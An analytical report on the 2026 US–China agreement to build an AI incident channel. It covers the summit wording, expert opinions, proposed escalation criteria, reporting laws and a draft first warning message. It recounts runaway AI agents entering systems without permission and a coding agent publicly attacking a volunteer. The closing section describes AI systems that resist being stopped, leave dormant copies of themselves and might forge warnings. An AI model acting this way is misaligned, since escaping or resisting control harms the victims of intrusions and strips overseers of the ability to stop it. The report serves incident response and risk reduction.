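The United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents. Bessent had focused on such a channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At those meetings, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump seemed less eager for change. He wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology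 "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

### The September texts compared

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its account that night, and China published its own the next day in Chinese and English. The table compares the White House wording, as quoted by The Korea Times, with Xinhua's English text (*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026) and a translation of its Chinese text (*中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026).

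| Subject | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" | Both sides agree to establish an AI dialogue |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
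| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Both sides agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts are almost identical on the channel. Each treats it as still to be built, and none requires either government to send or answer a warning. The 1963 hotline agreement at least required the US and Soviet governments to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to their leaders.

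The most visible difference is the name. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's current term for AI in general. Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but in the US government's usage, an ordinary AI agent breaking into a website would count as an SI incident.

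The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is harmless by itself, but it shows that two governments can describe the same conversation differently when they have no joint text.

The two accounts also leave unclear whether the dialogue had already begun. The White House treated it as established, and both governments referred to the "next" exchange, as if Bessent's talks before the summit had been the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as inaugural.

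According to China's text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text doesn't cover how this second line of communication would relate to the AI channel. If a runaway agent entered a military network, officials could reasonably use either one, so the offices running them would need a quick way to pass messages to each other.

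### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two governments were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. The words "promptly" and "serious" go further than the September texts, though he gave no deadline and didn't say how serious an incident had to be. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, which could mean explaining how a test works without disclosing what a particular model can do. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and its quotation about model testing matches the one in The Straits Times.

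Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way meeting that day, and told a press conference that the three leaders broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what those would be, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz, a Czech news site.

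The next day Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives at least three versions of it:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

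These are quite different rules. A warship whose defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule, but probably not the third, because the ship is not launching an operation. None of the three versions defines involvement. An officer who spends five seconds approving each target on a computer's list is involved, but may be adding very little judgement.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators can't easily tell which decisions matter most, so the rule is harder to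 write.

### What is written, said and undefined

| Subject | Basis | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | White House announcement | The role of AI in warning and advice |
| AI dialogue | Both governments' texts | Participants, agenda and how often they meet |
| Incident channel | Both governments' texts | What counts as an incident, what a warning must contain, and who sends and receives it |
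| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Whether it would include any test results |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Which decisions, and how much human involvement |
| Minimal "guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Everything, by his own account |

There is no public sign that the channel was operating by late November 2026. In September, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no start date. On 10 November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting it up, and AsiaOne's report of his interview after Shenzhen doesn't mention the channel.

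Neither government has publicly named an office to staff it. Bessent has led the American side of the talks, but a Treasury secretary can't be on call around the clock. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff.

The closest thing to a notification threshold is the American proposal from before the summit, which covered incidents that threaten national security. Triolo expected a lower threshold, triggered when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If the Medicare intrusion had happened in China, it would clearly have met Triolo's threshold, but American officials might well have decided that a portal of aggregate statistics had nothing to do with national security. The American threshold would mean fewer messages to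 handle, but it would also leave out the small incidents through which the two offices could learn to trust each other.

The form of the November exchange is equally unclear. The Korea Times wrote in September that it was probably the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the first exchange the two governments had scheduled in writing was between two leaders who, according to Trump, left the definitions for later. A separate meeting of specialists could have achieved more, but the AsiaOne and VOA reports on the results of the Shenzhen meeting don't describe one.

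### Is it worth talking?

Supporters of talks in Washington mostly have limited aims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he sees room for warnings about incidents that cause serious harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA before Shenzhen that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

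Triolo's support depends on both governments first requiring their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, as Australia now plans to do. He thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, provided that it protects sensitive information.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more sceptical, arguing that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Even so, he thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His doubts about how far talks can go are compatible with Chan's support for a simple warning line.

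Chinese scholars make a similar case for narrow cooperation. These views come from aisafetychina, which stresses that they are not government policy. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She suggested technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, a shared vocabulary and a way to communicate about incidents. She published this the week of the Beijing summit, four months before the governments announced the channel.

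Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms. She wrote that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or cloud services. An American official might answer that some of those restrictions are about security, since the same rented computers can train commercial or military models.

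Chinese officials have larger ambitions for the dialogue. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should guard against risks and also discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the United Nations to have a central role. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios ruled this out soon after the summit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in line with Trump's general rejection of global rules. An incident channel can work without resolving this disagreement. But if Beijing decides that the dialogue must lead to global rules, it may lose interest in talks that produce only an incident channel.

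### The claim that America can talk because it leads

Bessent said in May that the talks would probably not be happening if China were ahead. Chan makes the related point that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more political room to approve them. This is a plausible account of the domestic politics, since a president who says he is winning is harder to accuse of weakness.

American officials' belief that they were ahead explains the timing less well, because they also believed this in 2025, when there were no talks. The bigger change in 2026 was in what the models could do. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks before the Beijing summit, and Bessent mentioned it in the interview where he described the planned talks. A paper from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign-policy think tank, also cited Mythos in arguing that the two countries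 should manage AI risks together.

Some Chinese commentators believe the opposite about who is ahead. According to Asia Times, they think Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each government can therefore tell its public that the other needed the talks. This is convenient for diplomacy, but it makes the talks depend on a belief about who is ahead, which new models could overturn. If the United States talks only while it leads, it may stop when China catches up. The talks would matter more by then, because developers in both countries would be running agents capable of causing serious accidents.

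Calls in September to slow AI development met similar suspicions. Trump suggested that the fears behind them were a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state-backed media suggested that they were meant to help America, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com. A warning line avoids most of this problem because it does not slow any country's AI development.

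### Did the talks loosen chip controls?

Another objection is that Beijing wants AI talks mainly to weaken American controls on chips. This has some basis, since the Chinese delegation raised the controls in Geneva in 2024. Washington might also hesitate to impose new controls while trying to keep the dialogue friendly.

If the talks had this effect, controls should have loosened as the talks progressed, but the main loosening came earlier. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, five months before he and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls with measures that also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. After the meeting, according to Bessent, the H200 was still the most advanced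 chip that China could buy under licence.

So the published record does not support the claim that the talks led to easier access to chips. The talks could still have delayed or limited the Commerce Department's measures. The November measures also came during a scandal over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia's best chips to China, which would have made leniency politically difficult, so they may be a poor guide to what Washington would do at a calmer time.

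It's also unclear how much Beijing wanted the chips on offer. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own, though he thought they were many years behind. The Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expected more American curbs and argued that these would only make China more self-sufficient. They don't seem to have expected the dialogue to ease the curbs.

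The objection could become stronger later. Bessent handles both the AI talks and the trade negotiations, and he has publicly described differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions. An official responsible for all these issues could easily trade a concession on one for progress on another. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the tariff truce as unfinished business for that meeting. If the incident channel becomes part of such a bargain, either side could suspend it over a trade dispute, such as one about soybeans. A permanent office with no role in trade would be a safer home for the channel.

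The November measures were also a small test of the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' concern that the measures would strain relations, but Xi still met Trump three days later and discussed AI with him. In August 2022, by contrast, Beijing cancelled talks within days of Pelosi's visit. The November test was an easy one, though, because Xi was hosting the summit and cancelling would have embarrassed him.

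### Shared interest or summit diplomacy?

Leaders need something to announce at a summit, and an AI channel is easy to announce. The September meeting produced few other results. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* suggested that the meeting's biggest result might be that the two leaders would keep meeting. Nearly every public step on AI since 2024 has come at or around a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents, with little visible work in between.

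The announcement is only weak evidence that the two governments want warnings, as an invented example shows. Suppose an observer thinks they are equally likely to want warnings or to want only good news for a summit. Suppose also that governments that want warnings would agree to a one-sentence channel 90% of the time, and those that want only good news would do so 60% of the time. The agreement then raises the probability that the two governments want warnings from 50% to only 60%. Naming a staffed office and testing the line would take more effort. If 60% of governments that want warnings would do both within a year, but only 10% of the others would, seeing both done would raise the probability from 50% to about 86%.

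The channel's origin is somewhat better evidence. The United States proposed an alert system, and it is also the side more likely to have to disclose an incident, because the publicly known runaway agents of 2026 came from American developers. A government in that position benefits from setting up a channel in advance, because a warning through an established office is more believable than a sudden denial. Washington also had a more competitive motive. Bessent says "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, so he may have been thinking mainly of warnings that China would send.

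China's interest is harder to judge because China is likely to receive most of the early warnings, so it gains information and gives up almost nothing. Chinese scholars had recommended such a channel before the summer's intrusions, and the two governments described it in nearly the same words, so they probably agree to some extent about the risk of a misunderstanding. But there is still no public evidence that either government has used the channel, and the 2026 talks have not required Beijing to disclose its own accidents.

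## Designs for an AI incident channel

Researchers have proposed many of the details that the United States and China left open when they agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026. Designing the channel is easier than making sure a government learns of an accident in time to warn anyone. Today's reporting laws would probably not have covered the Medicare intrusion.

### A hotline or a standing dialogue

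Ruhl made an early case for an AI hotline in 2024. It could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, and it would cover both military and civilian AI. In one of his scenarios, an autonomous American military craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China that nobody ordered what the craft does next. In another, an AI from a laboratory in a third country starts accumulating money on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and China calls the United States. The second call is easier to imagine because neither government would have to admit fault.

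Ruhl's models are the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. In the agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents, planned missile launches, and unexplained events such as unidentified objects picked up by missile-warning systems. An AI channel would also need to cover unexplained events, because the victim of an intrusion will sometimes notice it first and want to ask about it. Ruhl would add notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That is a much bigger request, because a rival can see a missile launch for itself but may have no other way to learn about a training run.

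The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes something closer to a permanent committee. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
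- consulting after an incident and reviewing it

Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group. Subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would work under it on military and civilian matters. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as the stray craft Ruhl describes.

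Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime agreement as their model. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and benefits both. The maritime talks survived several crises, but Beijing cancelled them over Taiwan in 2022. This record supports using the format for definitions and reviews, which can wait a year if necessary, but is much less reassuring for urgent warnings.

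Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's earlier IAPS proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the Beijing summit in May 2026, focuses on those warnings. Elmgren and Koh consider the existing lines inadequate because the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call and has no AI specialists, and because Chinese officials left the leaders' hotline unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, which they expect political disputes to disrupt less than a military one. They want both sides to use it routinely so that it works in an emergency.

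They also consider whether China would demand concessions in return for joining. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both want it, and they see signs that Beijing does. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". This is fair evidence that Beijing is concerned about AI accidents at home, but weaker evidence that it would join without demanding concessions, since it could worry about accidents and still see that Washington wants the channel more.

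MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favor a more limited approach, in which the talks would be a modest exchange of technical practices and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. Such exchanges would be a good way to work out definitions, but they would not help a duty officer who urgently needs to reach someone between meetings.

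### Deciding which incidents to report

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare intrusion would not qualify, because it endangered nobody and required only a repair to one website. But if the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for espionage.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed rule in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and a longer companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reduced 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, to eight criteria. An assessor applies these in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if other countries should at least know, and "discard" if no international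 response is needed.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If clearly not, discard. If unsure, keep it and investigate. |
| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard, though the researchers propose no exclusions of their own. |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has an AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen a dangerous model's parameters without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop its system? | If any answer is yes, escalate. |
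| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If yes, assess their harm together. |
| 5. Severity | Has any one kind of harm reached Level 4 or 5? | If yes, escalate. |
| 6. Spread | Has it harmed two or more countries, or is harm still spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert, depending on what containment requires. |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? | If yes, escalate. |
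| 8. Near miss | Did the world narrowly avoid Level 4 or 5 harm from a failure that other systems may share? | If yes, alert. If not, discard. |

A single incident is enough to set off an immediate trigger, just as a single case of smallpox requires notification under the health regulations. A developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon but never learn whether anyone built it, so requiring proof of harm would usually delay notification until it was too late.

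The severity scale runs from negligible (1) through minor, substantial and severe to catastrophic (5), and each kind of harm, such as injury, financial loss or loss of privacy, gets a separate score. To find patterns, the assessor looks for incidents within about 30 days that share a technical cause, such as the same model. The period is 60 days for incidents that involve a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for incidents that involve the same behaviour in different models.

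When harm is still spreading, the assessor escalates if the harm can cross a border and another country must act to contain it. An alert is enough if no other country needs to act and the harm can be undone.

For irreversibility, the assessor asks four questions in turn. Can anyone halt the harm? Can the developer regain control? Can engineers restore the damaged systems? Can society recover what it lost, such as trust in a public service? Gomez and colleagues give each layer a value *D* between 0 and 1, the share of the change that nobody can undo. If the developer can't regain control, *D* is 1 for every later layer too. They put *D* into a formula for the total loss:

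*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. Suppose an agent wipes the records of 1,000 clinics, and each set is worth $20,000. If backups restore 90% of the data, *D* is 0.1 and the permanent loss is $2 million plus *C*ᵣ. If the agent has ruined the backups as well, the loss is $20 million plus *C*ᵣ. On the first day nobody has tested the backups, so the assessor assumes the worst plausible *D*. This follows the argument in environmental economics that there is value in keeping options open when damage may be permanent and more information is expected soon. Calling an incident minor too early may waste the only chance to contain it.

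The drawback is false alarms, because a first report can rarely rule out the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's developers record 400 unauthorised entries a year and that its rival would want an urgent warning about eight of them. A strict rule that produces ten messages might catch five of the eight. A loose rule that produces 80 might catch all eight, but only one message in ten would be urgent, and the recipient would soon stop reading them carefully. Based on Gomez and colleagues' three results, the channel could send the "escalate" cases at once and collect the "alert" cases in a weekly list.

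### How the researchers tested the criteria

The researchers applied the criteria to ten recent incidents, asked what evidence would have been available at each point, and then varied the details to see when the result would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a 2025 campaign in which a hacking group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude for espionage. The researchers report that the campaign triggered immediate escalation, but it isn't clear which of the three triggers it met, since Anthropic detected and disrupted it. It would still have escalated under the spread criterion if it harmed several countries. Elmgren and Koh would keep this kind of incident off a US–China line, because they want to handle deliberate state attacks elsewhere.

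Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to score. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might score only 2 or 3. According to the workshop paper, adding the images together pushed the case over the severity threshold. According to the companion paper, no single kind of harm reached Level 4, and the case was escalated because it spread across borders. Either way, the case suggests that the severity scale is better suited to technical failures than to harms like humiliation.

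Military incidents are another gap. The researchers discarded reports that Israel's army used AI systems to choose targets with little human review, although they thought this case might be the most severe of the ten. They applied a military exclusion, even though their own framework recommends against one. They suggest that such cases could at least go to another body. Between the United States and China, that body would have to be military, because a malfunctioning weapon is the accident most likely to look like an attack.

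The test has clear limits, some of which the authors admit. It covers only ten incidents, and other assessors might score them differently. There was no agreed list of right answers, so when the authors say the criteria "correctly" caught an incident, they mean the result matched their own judgement. The exercise is more useful for finding ambiguous questions, several of which came up in the Medicare case.

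### The Medicare intrusion as a worked example

The result for Medicare depends on who applies the criteria and when. The table gives a plausible reading at three points.

| Criterion | Australia on 19 June, if staff had looked | OpenAI on 12 August | After the October hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unknown: a person could have done it | An AI agent | An AI agent |
| Developer's control | Unknown | This agent has finished, but others may have got out | Better, with live monitoring of tests |
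| Pattern | None visible | Probably linked to Hugging Face | Several government sites, and similar cases at other developers |
| Severity | Unclear | Probably minor | Probably minor, though the model had viewed credentials |
| Spread | One country | One country, or two with Hugging Face | The same |
| Result | Keep and investigate | Discard, alert or escalate | Alert or escalate |

The first difficulty is deciding when the trigger for loss of control applies. OpenAI could presumably have switched the agent off in June if it had known what the agent was doing, but it didn't know. On a strict reading, it had no *confirmed* ability to intervene, so the case should escalate at once. Gomez and colleagues seem to read the trigger more narrowly. In one of their ten cases, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the agent's operator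 or underlying model, yet Gomez and colleagues classed the case only as an alert.

The link to Hugging Face matters even more because it could trigger escalation. The two break-ins were about three weeks apart, which is within both the 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause and the 90-day window for similar behavior by different models. The Medicare intrusion alone harmed one country, but the two intrusions together harmed Australia and the United States, and confirmed harm in two countries requires escalation. However, the framework requires the assessor to add up the severity of linked incidents but doesn't specify whether to add up the countries too.

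If neither of these points leads to escalation, the irreversibility criterion probably won't either. Nobody can make a model's owner prove that the model has forgotten non-public statistics, but the loss of those statistics hardly affects other countries. Under the remaining criterion, which covers near misses, the same failure could clearly occur at other developers because it already has. But nothing averted a disaster at the portal; the agent happened to enter a system that held little of value. The paper acknowledges that it has not worked out how to treat harm avoided by luck.

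So a careful assessor at OpenAI could have justified any of the three results in August. Rivals could avoid much of this difficulty in their channel by also asking whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack. Gomez and colleagues left intent out because investigators rarely know it at the start, which makes sense when the aim is to contain harm. Assessors can answer the extra question without knowing the intent, by considering how the event looks from outside. The answer would be yes for any unexplained entry into a Chinese government system from American servers.

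### Reporting duties at home

None of these criteria helps unless the developer tells its government. The main reporting rules differ widely.

| Place | First report goes to | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (since January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
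| New York (from January 2027) | A new state office for AI | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| European Union | The EU's AI Office | Between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| China (since November 2025) | A regulator and the police, or the local internet authority | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | Fairly serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved |

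The EU figures come from the code of practice for general-purpose AI. It allows 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The underlying law requires reports "without undue delay".

China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, but its rules mainly concern operators whose own networks are affected. A Chinese developer whose agent damages a network in Ohio might not have to report anything under them. The American laws do apply to the developer, but they mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt.

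In the Medicare case, OpenAI probably had no duty to report under California's law, since the agent injured nobody. If the law had covered the intrusion, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have made it due by 15 August. Changing what triggers a report would therefore matter more than shortening the deadline. Gomez and colleagues recommend triggers based on what developers can see, such as a model's behaviour. An obvious trigger is any entry by an AI system into a computer that its developer had no permission to use.

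Vague legal tests cause a similar problem. Under the EU's AI Act, one kind of serious incident is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An engineer responding to an incident can hardly judge whether such a breach has occurred. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests agreeing on measurable substitutes for such tests before an incident occurs.

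The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, listed several of developers' concerns in slides for an American government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against rules that accidentally create a duty to report when a company shares a safety lesson with others. The second warning is convincing, because companies would respond to such rules by telling each other less. The first deserves more suspicion, because companies benefit from long deadlines and OpenAI's 29-day delay began with a wish to understand the facts. A short first report like the US Navy's would address most of the concern about deadlines.

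### From the company to the rival government

With suitable laws in place, a warning would travel in four steps:

1. The developer's staff notice that an agent has got out, stop it and preserve the logs.
2. The developer sends a short report to one national office.
3. That office passes it to the channel's duty officer and asks the military and intelligence agencies whether they were involved.
4. The duty officer warns the other country's duty officer, who finds and tells the victim.

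The American route has a gap at step 2. California's law permits its emergency office to pass reports to the federal government but doesn't require it to, and no federal office clearly has the job of receiving them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with some role, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or holding risk talks with a rival. It describes a similar problem in China, where the internet regulator, several ministries, the police and the army all have a claim to responsibility.

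Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests new models for the main American developers. The State Department also runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose director is a diplomat and whose deputy is a military officer. An AI centre could have a diplomat as director and a deputy from CAISI. In China, Elmgren and Koh would pair the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, or let CAC lead.

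The choice depends partly on what the channel is for. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, also favours CAC for talks on testing frontier models, but thinks Bessent's natural counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng and that China's main planning agency suits a broad conversation on AI policy. The person who negotiates the agreement needn't be the one who answers urgent messages at night. CAC has the better case for that job, because its staff could understand a technical message without first sending it up to political leaders. But it may have little authority over the security services, which would be deciding at the same time whether the intrusion was espionage.

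The fourth step is easy to forget. A warning could reach Beijing but sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did, before it gets to a provincial hospital.

### The first message

Suppose again that the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese province. A first notice on 12 August could have read like this:

> Provisional notice 1. On 18 June, US time, an AI agent run by an American company entered the health statistics portal named below without permission. The agent has stopped and the company has kept its logs. We are checking whether it reached other systems and whether any government body was involved. Please confirm receipt. We will write again within 24 hours.

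The government sending the notice admits where the agent came from. Elmgren and Koh say their channel would not be used for attribution, but a warning that omits the agent's origin would be nearly useless. They could keep the rule by treating it as a ban on accusing others, which would still let a government admit responsibility.

The notice also leaves open whether a government body was involved, so that American officials don't have to retract an early denial, as they had to in the earlier example of a Chinese insurance system.

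The company could include a hash of its logs in the notice to make later evidence more credible. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The hash doesn't reveal what the logs contain, but if the governments agree months later to let someone read them, the reader can check that nobody has edited them since the notice. This check can't detect changes made before the hash was computed, so a deceitful government could still send a doctored log with a valid hash.

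If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the victim needs to close it, but describing the flaw would also show the rival's hackers how to break in elsewhere. In China, rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and some American researchers suspect that the intelligence services read those reports. The first notice could therefore explain how to stop the intrusion without explaining how it worked, for instance by advising the victim to take the portal offline. The sender could tell the software maker at the same time and give everyone the full details when a repair is ready. The victim would lose its website for a while, which is tolerable for a site that publishes health statistics but would be a poor solution for a hospital.

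Both sides also need to know that a message is real. AI can clone an official's voice, so a phone call is weak evidence of who is speaking, and a forged warning could start a crisis. In 1963 Washington and Moscow used their embassies to exchange the tapes for encoding hotline messages. The modern equivalent is for officials to exchange digital keys in person and use them to sign and verify each message. If a call seems odd, the recipient can call back on a number agreed in advance.

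*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using an agreed technical channel before blaming anyone in public. This would give the accused government a chance to check its developers' logs. A government that has been hacked may be unwilling to wait, but it would probably accept a limit of a day or two more easily than an open-ended promise of silence.

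### Receipts, questions and silence

The channel is most likely to fail because nobody answers, given how often Beijing has left calls unanswered. Requiring only an acknowledgement would help. A Chinese duty officer may need the leadership's permission to discuss an incident, but both governments could give their officers permanent permission to reply "received", which would not mean accepting the sender's explanation. If no reply arrives within, say, 30 minutes, the sender would try a second route, such as the embassy or the national computer emergency teams. Even an unanswered notice leaves a dated record, which could help the sender if the other side later accuses it of hiding the incident.

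The recipient will then want to know whether the system is still running, when the developer lost control, which accounts the agent used, and what it copied. The two sides can agree on a standard list of such questions and allow "we decline to answer" as a reply, so the recipient can tell whether the other side is withholding information or hasn't read the message.

The channel could also make unreported accidents more dangerous. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 intrusions were accidents, so a victim with no other information would put the chance of an accident at 20%. If the owners of the runaway agents report half of those accidents in advance, 10 of the 90 unannounced intrusions are accidents, and the chance falls to about 11%. An accident that the agent's owner hasn't noticed then looks more like an attack than it did before the channel existed. The two sides should therefore agree that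 the absence of a warning does not prove an attack, and that a victim will ask before it retaliates. A victim won't always ask, but an agreed way to do so makes it a little more likely.

### When the AI works against its controllers

A warning should also include whether the system resists attempts to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the most serious cases into accidental ones and adversarial ones, in which the adversary is the AI itself rather than a rival state. An accidental case, such as many trading agents exhausting a market's cash faster than people can react, ends when someone disconnects the agents from each other. An adversarial system adapts, so a measure that works once may not work again.

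| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used as a defence |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response |
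| Class 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between them | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that operators install in advance and that act automatically, as stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have. Adversarial cases require deliberate, escalating steps that national security officials must authorise. Operators must also remove the threat before they switch everything back on, because an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

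Drastic steps to contain an AI can look hostile. If China suddenly cut its internet links with the United States or shut down a region's power, American officials might think it was preparing for war, so a government taking such steps has its own reason to give notice. The AI might also read the warning or forge one, so the channel should run on equipment separate from ordinary networks, and its keys should stay off any machine an AI agent could reach.

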